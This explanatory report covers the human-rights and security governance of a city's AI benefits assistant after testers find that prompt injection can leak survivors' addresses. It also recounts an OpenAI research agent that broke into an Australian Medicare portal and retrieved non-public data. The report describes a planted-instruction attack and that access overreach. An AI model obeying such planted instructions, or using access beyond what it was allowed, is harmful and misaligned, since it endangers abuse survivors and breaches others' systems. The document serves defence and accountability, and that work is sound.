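| Testers report a leak, managers launch anyway, and a former partner uses it | Contributor |
| Nobody tested for a well-known attack, and it works | Contributor, because the organisation should have known |
| A new attack succeeds despite good tests and prompt repairs | Directly linked |
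| The organisation learns of the new attack and does nothing | Increasingly a contributor |

The term "directly linked" doesn't fit outsiders well, because a former partner who plants an instruction has no business relationship with the city. The city is more clearly linked to the supplier whose software let him in. If the city keeps using that software without pressing for a repair, it can go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. The OECD makes the same point about a company that keeps buying from a data-labelling firm whose workers report psychological harm.

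An attacker is to blame for choosing to break the law, but the company is still responsible for its own part in the harm. A shelter that leaves its front door unlocked has failed its residents, even though the intruder commits the assault. The company has a much stronger case for blaming only the attacker when no reasonable precaution would have stopped the attack.

Once the testers have reported the leak, the city can no longer say that it did not know. If it leaves the assistant unchanged and someone uses the flaw, the city will almost certainly have contributed to the harm. Managers would not be safer if they avoided testing, because BSR's standard includes what a company should have known, and prompt injection is a familiar attack.

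### Choosing a response

| Response | What the city would do about the leak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data or the permission | Cut off the assistant's access to protected addresses | Staff have to handle 1,200 files themselves |
| Limit the function | Let the assistant open only the current applicant's file | It can no longer compare applications |
| Add human review | Have an official check each reply | A tired official may miss the address |
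| Delay | Postpone the next version until a repair passes a new test | Does nothing about the version in use |
| Withdraw | Switch the assistant off | Applicants depend on telephone and paper |
| Accept the remaining risk | Keep it running and record the reasons | Survivors bear the danger |

Blocking the assistant's access to protected addresses does not help a woman who has told nobody about the violence, because the city has not marked her address as protected. The city should therefore also limit the assistant to the current applicant's file, which protects people whether or not their addresses are marked.

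Human review offers less protection than one might expect, because officials would have to check about 110 applications a day, or 40,000 a year, and nothing about a stranger's address would show them it was wrong. Review could work if the software showed which file each fact came from.

Where severe harm is happening or imminent, the OECD says that developers should responsibly stop deploying the system until they can manage the risk. It calls for extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, before restarting a system that has proved capable of harm. For the city, a responsible shutdown means having staff ready to answer the telephone before switching the assistant off, because the shutdown interrupts the service. If an attack is already under way, the city should switch the assistant off first and then find staff.

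The OECD recommends writing a response plan before launch that covers which events trigger action, what each person's role is, which decisions are left to software, and how far the plan binds managers. Someone has to be able to decide to turn the system off at night, and an official who finds a leak at 2 a.m. should already know whether she is allowed to do so.

### Accepting a risk that others will bear

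The AI Act allows some remaining risk if it is judged acceptable. BSR rejects both "risk tolerance", in which an organisation accepts some harm and does little about it, and offsetting, in which benefits cancel out harms. The OECD is more permissive and suggests weighing a protective measure against other risks and the benefits of using the system.

The gap is narrower than it looks, because BSR concedes that perfect mitigation is impossible and that rights can conflict. The city can most easily defend accepting a risk if it has already taken every reasonable measure and keeps the risk on its list to reduce. Accepting the leak as the testers found it is hard to defend, since limiting access to files would remove most of the danger.

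The OECD asks companies to assign responsibility to senior staff with the means to act. Seniority is not enough if the same person will get credit for launching on time. The supplier and the project manager should not be able to accept a danger to residents' lives. In a city, the elected council could make that decision after receiving written advice from shelter staff and from a rights reviewer outside the project. If the reviewer finds a plausible threat to life that a reasonable measure would remove, the council should not be able to launch the system without that measure.

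Residents who are asked to accept the risk themselves often have no real choice. A woman who would have to sleep in her car if she refused has not freely agreed. Her agreement means more if she can apply by telephone without a longer wait, but she still cannot accept the risk for the friend who is sheltering her.

When the city accepts a risk, the written record should name the people who could be harmed, the measures the city rejected and why, and the person who signed. The acceptance should have an expiry date, and lapse early if someone publishes a better attack.

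### Evidence, contract terms and exit

The city cannot repair a supplier's model itself. The OECD suggests asking business partners about risks, which responsible AI standards they have committed to, when they expect to complete planned measures, and what remedies they have provided. After a serious finding, the city also needs the results of a repeat test, including the number of attempts and who made them.

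Contract terms can turn these requests into rights:

- notice of any suspected breach or serious flaw within 24 hours, to a person the city can reach at night
- repair deadlines based on harm to people instead of a technical score
- permission to test the system and to see the supplier's repeat tests
- the right to suspend the assistant without a penalty
- help with warning and compensating people
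- deletion of applicants' data when the contract ends, and a ban on fine-tuning with it.

If the supplier refuses to act, the city can use what the OECD calls leverage, its ability to change the supplier's behaviour. The OECD's suggestions include contact between senior managers, linking future orders to performance, approaching regulators, and warning that the customer may leave. Customers can also act together, within the limits of competition law. A hundred councils that use the same software firm could agree on one corrective plan with deadlines and a shared repeat test, which would put far more pressure on the firm than separate complaints.

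Suppliers also have leverage over customers. A developer that learns a buyer is using its system to track activists can withhold updates, support or server access.

The OECD treats ending the relationship as a last resort and often prefers to continue it when improvement is realistic. But the severity of the harm alone can justify leaving, and the city should not wait for several repairs to fail when a flaw could kill someone. The city's exit plan has to cover the people who depend on the service and how to move their files safely.

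When a customer has no alternative supplier, the OECD recommends that it report the problem internally, monitor the supplier and revisit the decision to stay when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the customer may benefit from explaining publicly why it stayed. Even if the city cannot stop using the system, it could still remove survivors' files from it.

### Security measures that burden people

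A measure that protects one resident can harm another:

| Measure | Threat it addresses | People it may burden |
|---|---|---|
| Logging conversations | Someone who keeps asking about the same person | Everyone who confides in the chatbot, since thieves can steal the log |
| Identity checks | An attacker who opens many accounts | Asylum seekers without papers, and people who fled without theirs |
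| Scanning on people's devices | Harmful content sent through encrypted services | Every user, suspected or not, if the scanning weakens encryption |
| Filters | Hidden instructions and abusive requests | A survivor whose account of violence looks like a threat |

The OECD lists customers' identity information among the ways to control misuse. BSR asks companies to look for risks that their own safeguards create. In its example, a chatbot refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur, so a measure against discrimination limits access to information.

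For such conflicts, BSR uses a method it calls counterbalancing, based on the reasoning of human rights courts. It asks:

1. Can the organisation still uphold the core of the restricted right in another way?
2. Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would other means achieve the aim?
4. Is it the least intrusive way to restrict the right?
5. Can the organisation apply it without discrimination?

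Courts often also ask whether the benefit is worth the burden, and a reviewer should add that question.

Suppose the supplier proposes to store every conversation in full for a year so that staff can spot a former partner who repeatedly asks about the same woman. The aim is legitimate, provided that the supplier cannot also use the conversations to train its next model. But the proposal fails the necessity test, because staff can spot the pattern from records of which account asked for whose file, when, and whether the assistant refused, without reading what thousands of other people wrote about their debts and illnesses.

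A narrower plan could pass. The city would keep that list of requests for six months, which is also the minimum time the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs. It would keep the full text only of conversations that trigger an alarm, for 30 days, and let two named officials read them. The city would tell residents this before they type anything, so they would keep some control over what they reveal. To check for discrimination, it would compare how often the alarm goes off for different languages and for families who share a phone.

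Victims may need the longer log as evidence, which is the best argument for it. The short list meets most of that need because it shows which account received whose file, and a resident who feels threatened could ask the city to preserve her own conversations. The list would reveal who is looking for whom, so it needs at least as much protection as the files.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

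Several EU laws may apply to the same attack. The deadlines for AI systems come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and those for products come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting duties.

| Rule | Who must report what | Deadline after becoming aware | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities |
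| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers: personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controllers: breaches likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people whose data leaked |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers: flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | National response team, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and affected users |

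The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to submit a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the initial notification for a severe incident. These duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to products already on the market. The reporting duties in Article 73 of the AI Act take effect at the same time as that Act's other high-risk duties.

Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a leak can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. When a provider reports such a breach, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. Providers can send an incomplete report first, but they must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A provider that wants to close a leak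 within the hour should therefore save a copy of the system and notify the authorities at once.

The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, and Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft in August 2026 (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. If one provider's agent leaked a child's school and another's leaked a bus timetable, each provider might see no serious incident.

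The Cyber Resilience Act often leaves out online services such as chatbots. Even where it applies, manufacturers do not have to report a flaw found by testers if nobody has maliciously exploited it, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The city would therefore learn of many flaws in its assistant only if its contract required the supplier to disclose them.

A proposal separate from the amendments to the AI Act would change the GDPR deadline for notifying the authority of a breach to 96 hours, and would require controllers to report only breaches likely to create a high risk. The EU's member states backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The changes are not yet law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament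 agrees its own position.

The higher threshold would weaken an important check. At present, a company that considers a leak a modest risk must still tell the authority, which can disagree and order the company to warn people. Under the proposal, the authority would hear only about leaks that the company considers serious. A company that saw the survivors' addresses as a few ordinary records might not tell anyone they had leaked.

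### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released in parliament:

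| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
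| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have now been told |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. The direct harm to people was therefore slight.

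The main harm from the late notice was that the agency lost the chance to fix the flaw sooner. For 83 days after the break-in, including at least 29 after OpenAI had recorded it, the agency had no warning from OpenAI that its server would carry out instructions from the public without a password. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. At that speed, someone could have exploited the flaw even in the day and a half that the email went unread.

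OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice validating and investigating the facts. Checking is reasonable, since false alarms waste a small agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, as EU law allows for serious incidents. It also made matters worse by sending the notice to a general mailbox, even though its chief executive had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email arrived.

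The portal's weak security again raises the question of whether the agency contributed to the harm. According to *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα*, from the Greek news site Dnews, Marles compared the portal's protection to a simple fence and the protection around national security information to a fortress. The portal's protection may be enough for vaccination totals, but if the same server had offered a way into patients' files, the agency could hardly have denied contributing to the harm.

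If this had happened in an EU country, none of the rules in the table above would clearly have required OpenAI to warn the agency. The agent took no personal data, it was not a high-risk system on the market, and OpenAI did not make the portal. Developers of the largest models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a report to a regulator does not fix a vulnerability in another organization's server. OpenAI did report its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, though *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) warns that future incidents of that kind may not be reportable.

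Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, but has not said how long companies will have. Companies that report in time may get some protection from penalties, which should make them less likely to wait until they are certain. The city can act sooner by publishing a security contact that someone checks day and night.

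### Remedy when nobody can undo the disclosure

Nobody can make a former partner forget an address, so the city has to combine several of the forms of remedy that the OECD lists:

| Form of remedy | What it could mean for the survivor |
|---|---|
| Restitution | A new safe home that she helps to choose, with moving costs and school places |
| Compensation | Money for lost wages, and for fear and distress |
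| Rehabilitation | Counselling, medical care and legal help |
| Satisfaction | A truthful account of what happened, and an apology |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Permanent removal of the assistant's access to protected addresses |

Relocation comes closest to restoring her safety, but only if it happens before he arrives. The city should have emergency money and a place ready, pay at once, and settle the bill with the supplier later. Some survivors will not want to move again and may prefer new locks, an alarm and a police contact who knows the case.

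Companies often offer credit monitoring after a data breach. This can reveal fraud, but it does not protect a woman from a violent man who wants to know where she lives. Useful monitoring for her would cover further attempts to open her file and any publication of her address, and would send warnings in a way she has chosen.

The city should take the same care when it first warns her. If it emailed an account that her former partner can read, he would learn that the address he obtained is real. The city should instead use the safe contact she gave when she applied, or go through the shelter, and offer help in the same conversation.

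The remedy depends on the harm. A patient whose employer has learned that he has HIV cannot undo the disclosure, but a lawyer can help him if the employer dismisses him. If an attacker corrupted benefit decisions instead of stealing data, the city can come much closer to full restitution by reopening the cases and paying what it owes with interest.

People also need a way to complain, including those who never used the assistant, such as the friend who took the survivor in. They should be able to complain by telephone, in the languages residents speak, and without going through the chatbot. A complainant should not have to prove how the leak happened, because the city and its supplier hold the logs. Accepting help should not require her to give up the right to go to court, where the GDPR allows claims for distress as well as financial loss. The OECD also mentions ombudspersons, national human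 rights institutions and independent audits of the system, which may be more credible than a city investigating itself.

Under the OECD's guidance, an organisation that is only linked to the harm does not have to provide the remedy itself, but it should press the business partner responsible to do so. That could leave a survivor waiting while the two organisations dispute whether the first is only linked to the harm. Emergency help should therefore not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

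### Publishing the findings

Little published evidence shows how human rights assessors use security tests, because companies had kept their full standalone assessments private when BSR reviewed the field in early 2025. BSR has published an assessment of the whole generative AI industry, but this cannot replace test results for a single system. It has also assessed Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signs of child sexual abuse, and Meta's expansion of end-to-end encryption, but neither is an AI product.

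Security results are easier to find, for example in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. But outsiders usually cannot check whether a company's human rights assessors saw those results, or whether a dangerous finding changed the product.

The OECD recommends publishing the main risks, the criteria for ranking them, the measures taken, and details of evaluations such as red teaming, while taking confidentiality and security into account. Public authorities will have to summarise their rights and data protection assessments in the EU's database of high-risk systems, so residents may learn more about a system from their city than from the company that built it.

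Publication also helps other buyers ask better questions and makes it harder for managers to hide a finding. The risk that attackers will read a report is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts, the groups and languages in the test, or the name of the official who accepted the remaining risk. Companies that withhold everything on security grounds are usually protecting themselves as well.

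Even a vague notice can help an attacker if it is published before the repair. An attacker who reads "uploaded documents can reveal addresses" knows where to start. To reduce this risk, early reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go only to a limited group. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how, in exceptional circumstances, ENISA at first receives only part of the information.

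Secrecy without a time limit gives the supplier little reason to fix a flaw quickly, and security researchers often set a deadline of about 90 days before they publish one. If the deadline passes and the leak isn't fixed, the city should not publish a working attack, because survivors would suffer for the supplier's delay. It should switch off the assistant's access to other applicants' files, warn the other cities that use the software, and publish its findings once those cities have had time to switch off access too.
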